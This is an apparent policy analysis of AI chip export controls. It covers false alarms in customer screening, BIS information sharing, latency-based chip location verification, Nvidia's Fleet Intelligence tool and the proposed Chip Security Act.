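Some small sellers face rules that did not exist when they made their plans. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) mentions International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company that set up its Asia-Pacific hub in Malaysia earlier in 2026. Months later, BIS began to require licences for AI chips sent there.

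Honest customers with Chinese links probably get more than their share of the false alarms. Suppose 200 of the 980 honest orders come from companies with a lawful connection to China, such as a minority shareholder in Beijing, clients there or a founder from Shanghai. If the check flags 70 of these orders and 28 of the other 780, it still flags 10 percent of honest orders overall. But the companies with Chinese links receive 71 percent of the false alarms, though they placed only a fifth of the honest orders.

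Some of this is hard to avoid, because the licensing test depends on whether a company's headquarters is in China. But the founder's birthplace is not part of the test, and a seller that treats a Chinese surname as a red flag creates extra work and treats buyers unfairly without learning where the company is run. Sellers would do better to ask every large buyer for the same documents and to accept a recent independent audit that the buyer can also show to other suppliers.

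Refusing doubtful customers also works against American policy. The Semiconductor Industry Association says export controls are already pushing many customers to suppliers outside the United States. A start-up in Kuala Lumpur that cannot get Nvidia chips might turn to Huawei.

### What inspections and shared records could add

An inspector who checks serial numbers can establish where a server is on that day, if the buyer does not control the visit. Congress raised BIS's budget for fiscal 2026 by 23 percent, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, so BIS should be able to afford more inspections. An auditor can also direct a video tour, which costs less. But the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* warns that video is easier to stage, and that a dishonest operator could even generate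 it with AI.

In nearly all the cases, the seller, the banks and the government each held different facts, and any two sets together would have looked much worse than one. Sharing information would address this problem.

BIS has already sent a list of about 700 foreign suppliers to exporters whose goods were turning up in Russian weapons, Export Compliance Daily reports. BIS said the suppliers were buying sensitive goods and sending them to Russia. It also uses what it calls Project Guardian requests to ask companies to look out for a particular buyer and contact an agent if that buyer makes an inquiry. Companies that cooperate can get a lighter penalty later, even in an unrelated case. BIS could do the same for AI chips, though a list of names goes out of date as buyers form new companies. Addresses and payers may be more useful to share because they are harder to replace.

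Sellers could also report to governments. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has urged Nvidia to disclose which companies buy its chips, to help prevent unauthorised re-exports. If every server maker reported serial numbers, customers and installation addresses, an official could see that three manufacturers were supplying the same building, which had room for only a third of their servers. Companies would want strict limits on who could see their customer lists. The database would also contain false declarations until somebody checked them, some naming customers as hard to find as ALX's client in Singapore.

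### Location checks in chips

Location verification is meant to show where chips are, whereas business records show where they were supposed to go. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives researcher Erich Grunewald's explanation of a method based on signal delay. A server at a known location sends a signal to the chip, which replies with cryptographic proof of its identity. The time this takes limits how far the chip can be from the server, because no signal travels faster than light.

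Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 600 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 300 kilometres of the server. A reply from Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 25 milliseconds. A slow reply proves much less, because a busy network also causes delays.

AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that Nvidia could add location verification with a firmware update, since its chips already have the necessary communication hardware. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found that verifying location with signals was more cost-effective than physical inspections, but concluded that the best system would probably combine signals with a small number of inspections.

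Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) relays CSET's finding that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. It can easily distinguish Malaysia from Shanghai, but it can't reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres. A well-resourced adversary might still make a chip appear to be somewhere it is allowed to be. IAPS adds that the method gives little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse.

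A chip that sends no signal is therefore a reason to ask questions, like a registry mismatch. The advantage of the chip check is that the seller can repeat it every month at little cost. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a maker checks 100,000 chips. Smugglers have diverted 500, which never reply, and 3 percent of the rest are silent because of repairs or network faults. At the first check, only 14 percent of the silent chips are diverted ones. If nine-tenths of the other silent chips come back each month, only about 30 of them are still silent at the third check, and diverted chips make up 94 percent of those silent at all three checks.

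A location check would have been most useful against buyers such as Company-1, whose early servers should have been sending signals from Thailand before it placed its later orders. It would not help with the Hangzhou client in the invented rental example, because those servers never leave Malaysia. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that rented capacity abroad supplies two-fifths of China's AI computing power. Even a perfect location check would not flag those chips, because they are outside China.

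Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. According to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*, the tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. It covers more than 100,000 chips, fewer than the 136,000 that Bloomberg counted in Megaspeed's imports alone. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia did not give a start date, list the chip models or say what would happen to companies that refuse.

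Nvidia reportedly says the signed self-reporting behind the tool works only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, which would exclude the H100s and H200s in most of the prosecutions. But Transformer reports a successful demonstration of delay-based checks with H100s, so the limit may come from Nvidia's product rather than the older chips.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require some form of chip monitoring. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. By November, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included it. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed to include it in the final version, according to unnamed people cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The Act was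 not yet law in early December because Congress still had to pass the defence bill, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

Eastland says the Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for AI chips sent abroad. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), an estimate of the House committee's version, lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possible mechanisms. If an attestation is enough, a dishonest buyer could comply by signing another statement. The Commerce Department could avoid this by requiring an independent check of at least some chips.

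Supporters and reporters also give different accounts of when chipmakers would have to notify the government. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* says they would have to report if they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, says they would report only after confirming a diversion. Waiting for confirmation would protect honest customers from false alarms, but it would also leave the decision to a company that profits from the sales, and the chips might be hard to recover by the time the company was sure.

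In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster says they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. Nvidia's own announcement has since made it hard to argue that tracking is impossible, at least for its newest chips.

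The Congressional Budget Office expects BIS to need the equivalent of ten more employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. It estimates that companies that need no licence would spend less than $214 million a year, because they would mostly hand over information they already have. That estimate excludes the cost of building trackers into chips whose export needs a licence, since federal budget law does not count licence conditions as mandates.

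The Act could also benefit honest buyers. An earlier draft published by the House Rules Committee says better detection of smuggling could allow larger and more streamlined shipments to partner countries. A Malaysian start-up whose chips had reported from the right place for a year could give its supplier much better evidence than a growth plan.

The Act would not let anyone switch off a diverted chip. Foster told MIT Technology Review that he plans to propose a stricter measure in 2027, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Under that proposal, operators of advanced chips would need licences, and each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting. This could make stolen or smuggled chips much less useful, but a mistaken refusal could stop a legitimate data centre from working.
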